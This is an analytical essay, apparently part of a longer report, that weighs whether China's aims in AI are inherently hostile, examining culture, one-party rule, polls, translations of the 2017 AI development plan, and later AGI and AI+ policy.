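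In his conclusion, Johnston cites studies that found the People's Republic had used violence in 72 per cent of its foreign policy crises, compared with 27 per cent for the Soviet Union and 18 per cent for the United States. These are proportions, so a superpower involved in many distant crises could have a low percentage and still use force more often than China. The figures are also more than 30 years old and reflect a period in which China fought in Korea and against India, the Soviet Union and Vietnam. China has not fought a major war since 1979.

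Confucian ideas could also make China more dangerous in some circumstances. In the late 1540s the Ming court, though fairly weak, considered a campaign to drive the Mongols from the Ordos, inside the great bend of the Yellow River, partly because some officials found "barbarian" control of formerly Chinese land intolerable. Writing in 2016 for the National Bureau of Asian Research, an American research institute, Christopher Ford argued that belief in China's superior virtue still lets Beijing describe almost any use of force as defensive and makes compromise harder to justify. That would be worrying in a dispute over Taiwan. But Ford's argument concerns how leaders justify a war to themselves, and does not imply that they want one with the West.

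### What a constant culture can explain

Anyone who explains Chinese policy by a lasting culture has to account for how much the policy has changed. China fought American troops in Korea in 1950, and by the early 1980s it was helping the United States monitor Soviet missile tests. Deng's reforms changed China's goals within a few years, and its culture can hardly have changed that fast.

A defender of the cultural explanation could answer that China's preference stayed the same while its opportunities changed. If Johnston is right that the tradition advises restraint in weakness and attack in strength, China would become more assertive as it grew richer. This reply is reasonable and fits the period since about 2009 fairly well. But it explains China's behaviour mainly by its growing power, and many theorists of international relations expect any rising state to behave in much the same way.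 The reply also explains little of the change under Deng, since China was militarily far weaker than both superpowers throughout.

Culture is also a doubtful guide to hostility because other societies with a Chinese heritage cooperate closely with the American armed forces. Most people in Taiwan are of Chinese descent, and its schools have long taught the Confucian classics. About three-quarters of Singapore's citizens are ethnic Chinese. Neither comparison is perfect, because a small island could not seek world leadership whatever its people believed. Taiwan's history is more useful because its aims have changed. In the 1960s the one-party government of Chiang Kai-shek planned to retake the mainland by force. It had largely given up the plan by the early 1970s, when Taiwan was still a dictatorship, and a reforming president formally ended the state of war with the Communists in 1991. Changes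 in power and government explain this shift much better than culture does, since the same culture accompanied both the plans for invasion and the acceptance of the status quo.

Singapore also shows why analysts should separate culture from government. One party has governed it since 1959, and its leaders have often defended limits on speech and protest as suited to Asian values. American officials sometimes criticise those limits, but they do not regard Singapore as an adversary.

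### The argument from one-party rule

China's system of rule is a much better basis than its culture for claiming that the country is inherently hostile. The Party's monopoly on power depends on preventing organised opposition and limiting what citizens can read. Free societies undermine both efforts, even when their governments don't intend to. Their newspapers investigate Chinese leaders' families, their universities shelter dissidents, and their existence shows Chinese citizens that a rich country can change its rulers by voting. No American president could credibly promise to stop any of this. So the Party has a lasting reason to fear liberal states, and perhaps to weaken them, however carefully those states behave.

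There is good evidence for the fear. In 2013 the Party sent officials a confidential notice, usually called Document No. 9, which was later leaked. It warned them against constitutional democracy, independent civil society and Western ideas of press freedom. Since it was not meant for foreigners or the public, it is probably a better guide to the leadership's thinking than a speech. Scobell and He report that the national security white paper of May 2025 called preserving the Party's ruling status "the most fundamental thing". They also quote Wang Jisi, a prominent Chinese scholar of the United States, who told American readers that China's elites see Washington as a "sinister challenge" to the Party's authority and think it has more ways to influence China than it had to influence the Soviet Union.

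The Party's fear of losing power can also produce conflict through the economy. A 2022 article by Margaret Pearson, Meg Rithmire and Kellee Tsai, summarised in the Fairbank Center's *Foreign Relations and Security*, describes how the Party extended its presence inside companies and began to reward political loyalty, both to protect its rule and to reduce its dependence on foreign technology. Other governments then began to see Chinese firms as arms of the state and restricted them, which made Beijing feel less secure and tighten its hold. Something similar has probably happened in AI. Foreign governments distrust Chinese models partly because of the Party's influence over the firms that make them, and American chip controls have given Beijing more reason to direct those firms.

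The argument from one-party rule has some of the same weakness as the argument from culture. One-party rule has also been constant since 1949, yet it did not prevent China's partnership with the United States in the 1970s and 1980s. Vietnam is also a one-party communist state, and in 2023 it raised its ties with the United States to the highest level it offers any country. Both governments had a stronger reason to cooperate, because China feared the Soviet Union and Vietnam fears China. One-party rule therefore seems to cause lasting friction that other interests can outweigh, and it does not by itself determine how severe the conflict becomes.

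The kind of one-party rule may matter more. A leadership that shares power, consults its ministries and tolerates some criticism may feel less threatened than one that does not, and may also get more accurate news from abroad. Tyler Jost's 2023 study of international crises, also described by the Fairbank Center, found that China is most likely to miscalculate when its institutions block or distort information before it reaches the leadership. This would make China more dangerous under some leaders even if its aims were no more hostile.

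The effect of American reassurance would depend on what the Party fears. Washington could credibly limit some things, such as government funding for opposition groups or official calls for regime change. It could not silence the American press or promise that the Chinese public would never prefer democracy. On this argument, only part of the conflict is negotiable. Herman goes much further, concluding that the Party must replace liberal societies with its own system. But a party that wants to survive could settle for keeping foreign ideas out, which is difficult but much easier than changing how other countries are governed.

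### Chinese and Western principles for AI

China's stated principles for AI mostly agree with Western ones, though they might be expected to differ sharply if the two political systems were irreconcilable. A committee of experts appointed by the Chinese government issued eight principles in June 2019 and a fuller set of ethical norms in September 2021. The closest Western equivalents are the principles that the OECD, an organisation of mostly rich democracies, adopted in May 2019 and the guidelines that a group of experts advising the European Union published in April 2019.

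| Subject | Chinese texts | Western texts |
|---|---|---|
| Fairness, privacy, safety and responsibility | All four appear | All four appear |
| Human control | People may refuse an AI service, leave it or halt the system (2021 norms) | Human agency and oversight (EU guidelines) |
| Individual and society | The public interest has priority, along with harmony between people and machines (2021 norms) | Individual dignity, freedom and autonomy are central |
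| Political values | Human rights, together with the ethics of each country or region (2021 norms) | The rule of law, human rights and democratic values (OECD) |

The differences are clearer in binding rules. China's 2023 regulation on generative AI requires public chatbots to uphold "core socialist values" and forbids them to produce material that incites the overthrow of the socialist system or undermines national unity and social stability. In practice this protects the Party's rule as well as public order, whereas no Western law gives a governing party such protection.

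China's endorsement of international AI principles is weak evidence of shared aims. In June 2019 it joined the other G20 governments in welcoming AI principles drawn from the OECD's, including the line about democratic values. In 2021 it joined the other members of UNESCO, the United Nations body for education, science and culture, in adopting a recommendation against using AI for mass surveillance, although it has one of the world's largest surveillance systems. Neither text was binding or enforceable, so China gave up little by agreeing to them.

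The disagreements are also weak evidence of hostility. The 2023 regulation covers services offered to the public in mainland China, so its direct purpose is to control what Chinese citizens read. Like the surveillance in Xinjiang, it restricts people at home without showing what the government wants abroad. The regulation also affects foreign users, because companies often release the same models abroad, and users there have found that some avoid questions about the 1989 Tiananmen massacre. This could simply be because firms train one model to satisfy their home regulator. Evidence that officials had ordered firms to slant the versions sold abroad would be stronger evidence of hostility.

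China hopes to influence other countries' rules. In *The Chinese approach to artificial intelligence*, Roberts, Cowls and colleagues (2020) report that the 2017 plan called for the first ethical norms by 2020 and ethical standards written into law by 2025. They also describe an ambition to lead in defining such norms. European Union officials talk openly about making Europe's AI law a model for the world, so the wish to set standards does not alone show that a state is hostile. The content of the standards could matter a good deal, particularly if they made it easier for other governments to track their critics. Roberts and colleagues thought the direction of Chinese policy would depend partly on how far the government's own interests outweighed its ethical concerns.

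### What opinion polls can show

A claim about Chinese values should fit what Chinese people say, though surveys in China need careful handling. Scobell and He report that in a 2024 survey by Tsinghua University's Center for International Security and Strategy, 87.5 per cent of Chinese respondents believed the United States aimed to "contain China's development", and almost half thought it was trying to subvert China's political system through "peaceful evolution". Yet about 80 per cent had a neutral or positive view of American citizens.

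These answers suggest fear of the American government more than hatred of the West. They fit the security dilemma well and are harder to reconcile with a culture hostile to Americans as such. But "neutral or positive" combines two different attitudes, and neutral is also a safe answer to give. The belief in containment comes partly from propaganda, since the Party encourages the idea that foreigners have always tried to hold China back. It also has some basis in fact, because American officials have said they mean to keep a lead over China in advanced chips and AI.

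Americans do not appear any friendlier. When the Pew Research Center surveyed 3,605 American adults in March 2025, 77 per cent had an unfavourable view of China and 33 per cent called it an enemy. Pew asked about a country, whereas the 80 per cent in the Tsinghua poll concerned a people, so the two figures do not show that Chinese people are more tolerant. The Pew survey does show that distrust of the other country can be widespread in a democracy, without a hostile tradition or one-party rule.

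Polls on AI itself show much more enthusiasm in China than in the United States. Ipsos surveyed 23,685 adults in 32 countries in April and May 2024. In China 83 per cent agreed that products and services using AI have more benefits than drawbacks, compared with 39 per cent in the United States. The Edelman Trust Barometer, published in early 2025, found that 72 per cent of respondents in China and 32 per cent in the United States trusted AI. Chinese people who answer online surveys tend to be more urban and better educated than the population as a whole, which probably raises the Chinese figures.

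This enthusiasm provides almost no evidence for or against hostility. In the Ipsos survey, Indonesia and Thailand came close to China, at 80 and 77 per cent, although neither has a communist government or seeks to overtake the United States. Optimism about AI may be common where incomes have risen alongside recent technology. In China, this optimism gives leaders a domestic reason to spread AI quickly, whatever their aims abroad.

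Censorship affects surveys in two ways. Some respondents hide their views, and others have formed theirs from restricted news. Researchers can estimate the first effect with a list experiment. They show one group several harmless statements and ask only how many each person agrees with. A second group sees the same list with a sensitive statement added. The difference between the groups' averages gives the proportion who agree with the sensitive statement, and nobody has to admit to it individually. Erin Baggott Carter, Brett Carter and Stephen Schick used this method in a 2024 study in *The China Quarterly*. About 90 per cent of Chinese respondents supported the Party when asked directly, but only 50 to 70 per cent did in the list experiments, and the researchers thought even that might be too high.

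A difference of 20 to 40 points is a reason to distrust answers to direct questions about the Party. Answers about America are not necessarily as unreliable, since the risks of answering differ. But the Tsinghua results match the official position almost exactly. Beijing accuses the American government of containment, and Xi said in San Francisco in 2023 that the hope of the relationship lay in the two peoples. Respondents could therefore have given the same answers out of caution or sincerity. A list experiment on attitudes to the United States would help to distinguish the two, although it could not show what people would think if they had access to uncensored news.

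Even accurate polls would measure the public's wishes, not the leadership's, and Chinese citizens cannot vote their leaders out. Public opinion still matters to the Party, which Scobell and He believe fears its own people's anger more than anything else. If the public is convinced that America wants to hold China back, Xi could find it politically risky to accept limits on AI that looked like surrender. This could make an agreement harder to reach even if China's leaders wanted one.

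## The 2017 plan: what it says and how it has been read

The 2017 plan is better evidence of the leadership's wishes than any poll, because the State Council issued it to meet requirements that the Party's Central Committee had set. Most people who argue about China's aims in AI quote only one phrase of it, the goal of becoming "the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030. That wording comes from DigiChina's *Full Translation* (2017), which four specialists in Chinese technology policy published twelve days after the plan's release, and it is more definite than the original Chinese. The rest of the plan is long, repetitive and mostly about industry.

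### How Chinese plans work

The Chinese text of the 2017 plan opens with a notice ordering provincial governments and ministries to carry it out, and a line below the notice marks the document for public release. The plan assigns overall coordination to a high-level group on science reform and daily work to a new office in the Ministry of Science and Technology. It calls for yearly assessments and a mid-term review but gives no figure for government spending.

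In December 2017 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology followed with a three-year action plan, available in English as DigiChina's *Translation* (2018). It covered eight kinds of product, including self-driving cars, service robots and drones, and set numerical targets for many of them. By 2020 Chinese medical imaging systems were to detect more than 95 per cent of certain common diseases, machine translation between Chinese and English was to be more than 85 per cent accurate, and smart televisions were to have over 90 per cent of their market. Facial recognition systems, which have obvious uses in policing, were to detect more than 97 per cent of faces in complex moving scenes. Officials could check most of these figures more easily than they could judge whether China had become an innovation centre.

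China's interest in AI predates the 2017 plan. Ding's *Deciphering China's AI Dream* (2018), a study for Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, traces much of it to earlier programmes. Four agencies issued a three-year AI plan in 2016, and the government added AI to its list of scientific "megaprojects" in February 2017. Tianjin announced a $5 billion AI fund a month before the State Council issued the 2017 plan. China's big technology companies had invested heavily in AI well before these measures, according to New America's *From Riding a Wave to Full Steam Ahead* (2018). Two professors who advised on the plan called AlphaGo's victory over Lee Sedol a "Sputnik moment", so the drafters were probably reacting to events abroad as well as extending older policies.

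Ministries also use plans to compete with each other. The 2016 plan had shared responsibility for AI among four agencies, but the 2017 plan put the new office in only one of them, the Ministry of Science and Technology. By the time the office opened, the government had named 15 bodies to take part. Ding sees this as a sign of infighting, which had also troubled a big science plan in the early 2000s. Some of the text may therefore be there to settle claims among ministries, and a foreign reader who treats every sentence as the considered aim of a united leadership will overestimate how deliberate the plan is.

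### The three stages

The plan divides the period to 2030 into three stages, each with a general aim and two targets for the size of the industry.

| By | Core AI industry | Related industries | General aim |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2020 | more than 150 billion yuan | more than 1 trillion yuan | Keep pace with the most advanced countries |
| 2025 | more than 400 billion yuan | more than 5 trillion yuan | Lead the world in some technologies and uses |
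| 2030 | more than 1 trillion yuan | more than 10 trillion yuan | Reach a world-leading level overall |

The first target required by far the fastest growth. Ding, using a market research firm's estimate, put the core industry at about 15 billion yuan in 2017, so it had to grow tenfold in three years. After that, growth of about 22 per cent a year would meet the 2025 target, and about 20 per cent a year from then on would meet the 2030 target.

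Ding explains that the figures measure gross output, meaning all of an industry's sales, both to final users and to other businesses. A chip counts once when its maker sells it, and again as part of the price of the server that contains it. The boundary between core and related industries is also unclear. The 2016 plan treated chips, sensors, basic software and fields such as computer vision as core AI, and put smart cars, wearable devices and robots in other categories. Since the targets for related industries are roughly seven to twelve times those for the core, the drafters seem to have expected most of the gain to come from ordinary businesses that use AI.

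### Competition, security and control

The 2017 plan calls AI "a new focus of international competition". It says that the major developed countries have adopted AI as a strategy to raise their competitiveness and protect their security, and that China must therefore plan at the national level and seize the "strategic initiative". A government caught in a security dilemma would describe its position much as the plan does, but a government that had always meant to overtake the United States would also have had reason to make this argument.

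DigiChina's translation of this passage uses "initiative" for two slightly different Chinese terms. In the original, the developed countries are trying to gain 主导权, the dominant or controlling position, while China must hold 战略主动, the strategic initiative. So the plan's strongest term for dominance describes what other countries want. This may only be politeness about China's own aims, and a related word appears where the plan encourages Chinese companies to take part in or lead international standard-setting. Still, anyone who cites the plan's vocabulary as proof that China wants dominance has to explain why the plan uses this term for other countries' aims.

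The plan is much blunter about control at home. It says AI should help the authorities "grasp group cognition and psychological changes in a timely manner" and describes its role in maintaining social stability as "irreplaceable". It calls for monitoring platforms, biometric identification and new police equipment, alongside better hospitals and care for the elderly. Its repeated references to "national security" also partly concern domestic control, because China's National Security Law of 2015 defines the term to include the safety of the political system. These passages are good evidence that the Party wanted AI to help keep it in power, but all the uses they describe are inside China.

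The plan says that China lacked major original results, lagged well behind developed countries in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips, and had far too few top researchers. This candour fits badly with Pillsbury's theory that China lulls its rivals by hiding its ambitions, because the government published its ambitions and its shortcomings together. It fits all the other accounts of China's intent about equally well, since any government that wants to spend more on a technology will explain that it is behind.

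The plan also lists dangers, including lost jobs, invasions of privacy and disruption of international relations, and calls for AI to remain "safe, reliable, and controllable". The Chinese word 安全 means both safety and security, so the aim is probably to protect both the public from faulty machines and the state from disorder. China also promises in the plan to work with other countries on laws, rules and shared problems such as "robot alienation", apparently meaning machines that escape human purposes. Making that promise in 2017 required no sacrifice, so it is weak evidence of China's intent. The more practical forms of cooperation serve China directly. The plan calls for foreign companies to open laboratories in China, Chinese companies to buy stakes in foreign ones, and universities to recruit leading scientists from abroad. A country that was behind in AI would want all of this whether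 or not it was hostile.

The plan refers only to "developed countries" and never names the United States, in Chinese or in translation. Officials were more explicit elsewhere. In October 2017 the Ministry of Science and Technology announced a chip project whose stated aim was to deliver 20 times the performance and energy efficiency of Nvidia's M40 chip. Ding also cites a book by researchers at Tencent and a government academy, who described the United States as defending its lead and wanted China to move from follower to leader. When the plan came out, Li Meng, a vice minister of science and technology, denied that it was aimed at the international status of "certain countries", according to Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017). He clearly meant the United States. Leaving it unnamed in the plan is therefore weak evidence of friendly intentions, though a document meant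 to rouse the country against an enemy would probably have named one.

### The task on military-civil fusion

Military-civil fusion is the fourth of the plan's six main tasks. The others concern research, the economy, society, infrastructure and large state science projects. The plan calls for regular contact among universities, research institutes, companies and arms makers, and for civilian scientists to join major defence projects. It says AI should support command decisions, equipment and war-gaming (军事推演, which DigiChina translated as "military deduction"). Results from defence laboratories should also pass to civilian industry.

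This task takes up a single paragraph, while each of the first three has four subsections. But the plan also covers military matters elsewhere. Its statement of overall direction calls for AI to be part of "the economy, society and national defense", and a later passage says that soldiers and civilians should share research platforms. Detailed military plans would be secret anyway, so the space given to the military in a public document is a poor guide to how much the PLA matters.

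Elsa Kania, one of DigiChina's four translators, saw the main danger in the combination of two policies, military-civil fusion and the use of foreign "innovation resources", in her first analysis, *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (2017). If Chinese companies acquire technology abroad and share what they have with the PLA, foreign research could strengthen China's military. This is a good reason for other governments to screen investments, but it concerns China's capability more than its intent.

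### One word in the 2030 goal

The plan's most quoted goal is for China to become 世界主要人工智能创新中心, literally "world main AI innovation centre". Chinese has no articles and seldom marks plurals, so an English translator must choose between "a" and "the". The adjective 主要 (*zhǔyào*) can mean "major", "main" or "primary".

English versions differ accordingly. The State Council's summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), uses modest wording, as do Xinhua, the state news agency, and Zhang's *China issues guideline for developing artificial intelligence* (2017). DigiChina's translation uses a stronger term, and another translation, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), is somewhere between. American commentators often went further than any of these and wrote of dominance.

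| English wording | Where it appears | What China would be aiming for |
|---|---|---|
| "an innovation center of artificial intelligence" | Zhang | A respectable place in the field |
| "a major center for AI innovation" | Xinhua | A place among the leaders, possibly beside the United States |
| "the major artificial intelligence innovation center of the world" | Foundation for Law and International Affairs | Probably first place |
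| "the world's primary AI innovation center" | DigiChina | First place, ahead of the United States |
| "dominate" | American commentary | Control of the field, with other countries dependent or shut out |

Elsewhere, the plan uses 主要 to mean both "major" and "main". In the passage on competition, 世界主要发达国家 has the same construction and plainly means "the world's major developed countries", of which there are several. But the goal for 2025 is for AI to become the 主要动力 ("main driving force") of industrial upgrading, where the word singles out one thing above the rest.

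The surrounding text also supports both readings. Under the plan, China should by 2030 have "important impact" in international AI research and join the front ranks of innovative countries, which sounds like a place among several leaders. It should also "occupy the commanding heights" of AI, which sounds like first place. The Chinese text qualifies the goal of reaching a world-leading level with 总体, "overall", which DigiChina's translation of that line omits. "A major centre" is perhaps the more natural reading of the phrase alone, but the whole passage makes "the primary centre" defensible too. Ding, whose translation also has "primary", takes the third stage to mean primacy. The drafters may never have needed to choose between the two meanings.

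The official English texts use the milder versions of the phrase but are otherwise mostly open. Xinhua's 2017 article reported, in the same sentence as the milder wording, that China aimed to lead the world in AI technology and applications by 2030, and the State Council's summary listed military command, equipment and drills among the uses of AI. Xinhua's *China accelerates AI development to build AI innovation center* (2024) used both "a major global AI innovation center" and "the world's major AI innovation center" within a few lines. The milder wording looks more like loose translation than a campaign to mislead foreigners.

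The choice of word matters because China can become a major centre alongside the United States, but it can become the primary centre only if the United States loses ground, at least in rank. The "primary" reading would support the view that China's leaders have chosen to displace the United States in this field, but it would not show that they mean to harm anyone. "Dominate" adds the idea of power over others, which neither the Chinese phrase nor any of these translations contains.

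### How readers have judged the plan

Americans at first reacted mostly with alarm. According to MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, cited the plan as proof that China threatened to overtake the United States, and senior officers treated it as evidence that America was falling behind in a new space race. Lorand Laskai, writing for the Council on Foreign Relations, called China's approach old-fashioned central planning, but also an opening move in a global race to dominate AI. A 2018 press report on the website of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS) found that American researchers saw the plan as a direct challenge.

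Some of this alarm was about American policy. Gregory Allen, an adjunct fellow at the same think tank, warned in *China’s Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* that without new money and vision, the United States might lose a "race for supremacy" in AI research. A writer who wants Washington to spend more has a reason to stress a rival's ambition, but the warning could still be right. Nor did the warning depend on Chinese malice, since a friendly competitor can also take the lead.

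The plan's own translators disagreed about it. In *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (Creemers, Triolo and colleagues, 2017), Rogier Creemers of the Leiden Asia Centre likened it to a Santa's wish list, with little on how to fulfil the wishes beyond spending money. He attributed the list's length to the Party's way of planning, in which leaders identify the fundamental tension of a historical period and derive from it layers of smaller problems that officials must solve. The tension at that time was between China's material needs and its lagging productivity. AI became an answer to many of the smaller problems, including the cost of health care in an ageing country and the conduct of civil servants. Creemers thought it a mistake to read the plan as a ploy for world domination, but also a mistake to dismiss it, because leaders had put real political capital behind it.

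Paul Triolo and Graham Webster saw in the plan the influence of the Ministry of Science and Technology, which was losing power and had tied AI to nearly every programme it ran. They doubted that the government would lead the work, since private companies had the data and could pay for the best people. Kania was more worried. She thought China might surpass the United States, and noted that its police already used facial recognition to track dissidents as well as criminals. All four had worked through the same text line by line, so their disagreement came more from the weight each gave to bureaucracy, companies and the army than from the plan's contents.

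Matt Sheehan of MacroPolo, then the Paulson Institute's think tank on China's economy, gave the best explanation for the grand headline goal. He read it as a signal to mayors, university presidents and provincial transport chiefs that Beijing would reward them for promoting AI. The plan had no detailed route to the goal, and could hardly have had one for a technology with so many uses. Local officials responded by buying AI products, subsidising companies and adapting roads and rules to suit them. MacroPolo later mapped such projects and found that most promoted particular applications, though the plan had also called for breakthroughs in basic research. Some projects would fail or distort markets, and many extended surveillance.

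If Sheehan is right, the phrase about 2030 was partly meant to get the attention of thousands of busy people, and a modest goal would have worked less well. Its ambition is then weak evidence of what the leaders want from other countries. But his account leaves open whether the leaders also mean it, and they may well do. In October 2018, Xi led a Politburo study session on AI, where he said that China should march "in the front ranks" of AI theory and hold the high ground in core technologies.

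In *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (CNAS, 2019), Allen took that session as proof that the leadership still wanted what the 2017 plan had called for. Allen had made four trips to China and met diplomats, military researchers and company executives. Allen described the two main aims as world leadership in AI and an end to dependence on foreign technology. The second had become urgent in 2018, when American export restrictions nearly bankrupted the telecoms company ZTE. Chinese officials told Allen that they feared an AI arms race, while China was aggressively pursuing military AI. Allen did not think this proved them insincere, because governments have often lamented arms races while taking part in them.

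Allen read one sentence of the plan too narrowly. According to Allen's report, the plan identified AI as a "historic opportunity" to leap ahead in national security technology. The plan's sentence describes an opportunity to develop AI in general and a leap in the nation's development and competitiveness, and it lists support for national security after economic and social development. Allen uses speeches by Chinese officers and arms makers to show that they did see a chance to overtake the American armed forces, but the plan's sentence is poor evidence that the State Council's main concern was military.

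Allen's comparison of China with the Soviet Union bears more directly on whether China's goals are inherently hostile. Both countries took Western technology by legal and illegal means. According to Allen, the Soviet Union gave the semiconductor equipment it obtained overwhelmingly to the military, and its civilian industry never became competitive. China has used foreign technology mainly to build companies that can sell to the world, and the plan tells officials to "follow the rules of the market". A state that always put military advantage ahead of commerce would be less likely to do this. This is moderate evidence at best against inherent hostility, because Allen thinks Chinese leaders chose commerce partly because they believed strong companies would make the country stronger militarily in the long run.

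Ding disputed several common beliefs about the plan, including that it was the work of a single, unified state and that China was already winning. To test the second belief, he estimated the Chinese and American shares of the world total in chips, data, research and commercial AI, and combined them into an index. China scored 17 out of 100 and the United States 33. China led only in data. For the two countries to score equally, data would have had to count more than four times as much as each of the other factors. Ding called these figures a first attempt. He concluded that economic benefit was the main immediate force behind China's AI policy, although he expected AI to have military uses and to strengthen the state's control over society.

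These readings are more compatible than they look. A plan can be a wish list, a ministry's bid for influence and a signal to mayors, and still reflect a sincere hope of overtaking the United States. Even the alarmed readers mostly inferred that China wanted to win. Herman's claim that China wants to replace liberal societies with its own system needs other evidence, because the plan does not discuss changing how other countries are governed.

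### American plans read the same way

One check on these inferences is to read American plans with the same suspicion. In late 2016 the Obama administration published three reports on AI, covering research, regulation and the economy. The press report that CNAS carried called the Chinese plan remarkably similar to them, and Ding thinks China's drafters probably knew them well. Foreign Policy made the same comparison in the headline of a 2017 article, *China Is Using America's Own Plan to Dominate the Future of Artificial Intelligence*. The American research strategy called for long-term investment, better cooperation between people and machines, work on ethics and safety, shared data, technical standards and more trained researchers, as does the Chinese plan. The American strategy also included figures showing that China had overtaken the United States in the number of journal articles on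 deep learning, the method behind most recent AI.

If China borrowed much of its plan from the Obama administration, the borrowed parts are hardly evidence of a hostility particular to China. The differences are more informative. Unlike China's plan, the American reports set no output targets and no date for leading the world, and they did not propose to monitor the public's state of mind. These differences reflect China's more interventionist economy and its government's fear of its own citizens more than how it means to treat other countries.

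The Trump administration's July 2025 plan, *Winning the Race*, is far more combative than either. It opens with the president's statement that the United States must achieve "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". It names China as a rival, tells officials to counter Chinese influence in international bodies, and calls for tighter controls on chip exports and wider use of AI in the armed forces. It also urges the government to export American AI to allies so that they will not depend on America's rivals. A Chinese analyst who read it as Schmidt and others read the 2017 plan would conclude, on more explicit evidence, that the United States was seeking supremacy.

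If such language proves hostility, then the United States is hostile too. Dominance by a democracy may be less dangerous, because voters, courts and a free press restrain its government, but that argument depends on the system of government and not on what either plan says. The comparison also has a limit, since by 2025 the United States was reacting to eight years of Chinese progress, including DeepSeek's. Its language shows that each side's ambitions can strengthen the other's, as the security dilemma predicts, but it cannot show what China's leaders wanted in 2017.

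### Why meeting the targets proves little

In January 2026 the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology estimated that China's core AI industry had exceeded 1.2 trillion yuan in 2025, three times the plan's target for that year and more than its target for 2030. Some people might take this as proof that Beijing carries out its plans, and so that the rest of the plan should be taken literally.

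The figures depend too heavily on what counts as AI to support much of an argument. One official figure for the industry's size in 2024 was more than 700 billion yuan, and another was more than 900 billion. A camera maker or software firm can be counted as an AI company after adding an AI feature to its products, which helps local officials meet their targets. The targets for related industries are even harder to check because almost any large business now uses AI somewhere.

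Much of the growth also came from a worldwide boom in demand, created by ChatGPT and its successors, that hardly anyone had predicted when the plan was drafted. Forecasts that Ding collected in 2018 put the global AI market in 2025 at anywhere from $644 million to $126 billion, while China's target for its own core industry was equivalent to about $60 billion. China might have passed its targets with a much weaker plan, and would probably have missed them without the boom, however determined its leaders were.

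Sales also do not measure technical leadership, since China's best public models still trail the American ones. Even with a reliable total, an analyst could not tell hostile aims from peaceful ones, because a government that wanted prosperity would be as pleased with a trillion-yuan industry as one that wanted supremacy. Judging intent from sales would require knowing how much of the money came from police cameras and military contracts and how much from phones, cars and advertising, and the published totals do not include that breakdown.

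## Later plans and the money behind them

Budgets are usually a better guide to aims than sales, because governments and companies must decide what they want before they spend. Analysts can usefully compare official texts with budgets on the disputed question of whether Beijing is racing to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), AI that matches or exceeds people at nearly all mental work. VandeHei sums up American thinking as a belief that the first country to build superintelligence, AI well beyond human ability, "wins everything". Chinese leaders who believed this would probably concentrate money, chips and researchers on a few enormous projects, while leaders who mainly wanted AI in factories, hospitals and government offices would spread them more widely.

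### One term with two meanings

Much of the argument depends on how to translate 通用人工智能 (*tongyong rengong zhineng*). The last four characters mean "artificial intelligence", and 通用 means "general" or "general-purpose". Chinese writers use the whole term for a future machine with human abilities, but also for any system that can do many tasks, in contrast to "specialised" AI that only recognises faces or plays go. English writers usually call the first AGI and the second general-purpose AI. Chinese officials often use the term in the second, looser sense. CCID (2025), a research institute under the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, prepared slides on the 通用人工智能 "industry" that gave market figures for large language models, the technology behind chatbots. CCID must have meant general-purpose AI, because no company was selling AGI.

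The 2017 plan lists "data-driven" mathematical models and theory of 通用人工智能 (artificial general intelligence, or AGI) as one research topic among many. In the Jamestown Foundation's *AGI Has Quietly Become Central to Beijing’s AI Strategy*, Johnson (2025) treats this as the start of a steady official effort to build AGI, and also cites the plan's call for AI with "strong generalization capabilities". But generalisation is an ordinary technical term for how well a system handles new data, and engineers also want it in narrow systems such as parcel sorters. According to the Carnegie Endowment (2025), an American think tank, Chinese leaders at the time mostly thought of AI as a set of particular applications, such as computer vision for surveillance.

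In April 2023, five months after OpenAI released ChatGPT, the Politburo called for the development of 通用人工智能 (literally "general artificial intelligence") and an "innovation ecosystem" around it. In early 2025, ChinaTalk examined this decision in a staged debate between someone who believes China is racing to AGI and a sceptic. Both agree that China's top leaders had not used the term before. The believer argues that they must have discussed human-level AI, since everyone else was discussing it. The sceptic points to a subsequent commentary in the People's Daily, the Party's newspaper, which contrasted specialised AI with systems that can do several tasks. The sceptic also notes that the industry ministry then offered money for "AGI" projects that aimed for data centres with just 1,024 chips, in a funding round that also covered the metaverse.

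The sceptic has the stronger argument. Chinese officials learn what a leadership phrase requires of them largely from such commentaries and funding rounds, and these pointed to something like a better chatbot. They are weaker evidence of what the leaders themselves had in mind.

### Xi's speeches, AI+ and the Five-Year Plan

Xi described AI as a field of international competition well before ChatGPT. At a Politburo study session in 2018, he called it a "key strategic lever" for gaining the initiative in global science and technology. At another session in April 2025, three months after DeepSeek released R1, he told the Politburo to "seize the decisive opportunity and win the advantage", and asked for AI hardware and software that China could control. Johnson reads this as tacit approval of AGI as a goal. However, none of the passages Johnson quotes from the session mentions AGI, and according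 to the official account, officials were also told to emphasise applications.

The choice of Zheng Nanning, a scientist at Xi'an Jiaotong University, to brief the 2025 session helps Johnson's case. According to Qian's *How China Hopes to Build AGI Through Self-Improvement* (2026), Zheng's idea of AGI is a machine that senses its surroundings, both physical and social, acts on them and adjusts to what it finds. The invitation shows that the leadership was willing to listen to someone who takes AGI seriously, but not that Xi was persuaded.

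The AI+ plan of August 2025 mostly concerns adoption. It set targets for the use of new AI devices and agents (programs that carry out tasks for their users) of more than 70 per cent by 2027 and more than 90 per cent by 2030. VandeHei describes the 2030 target too broadly, as integrating AI across 90 per cent of the economy. Chongqing's AI plan of July 2026 sets the same 90 per cent target for the city in nearly the same words. If a phone with a built-in assistant counts, routine phone replacement could meet much of the target without any action by officials.

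Johnson calls parts of AI+ "AGI-adjacent", including its support for large scientific models and for businesses built around agents. But a government with no interest in AGI would also support both if it wanted higher productivity. A later Carnegie Endowment paper (2025) describes AI+ as mainly a rallying signal, which leaves local governments and private investors to fill the gaps. Sheehan said much the same of the 2017 plan. In November 2026, officials from the National Development and Reform Commission again presented AI+ as a source of economic growth (China Daily, *Use of AI to expand across industries*, 2026).

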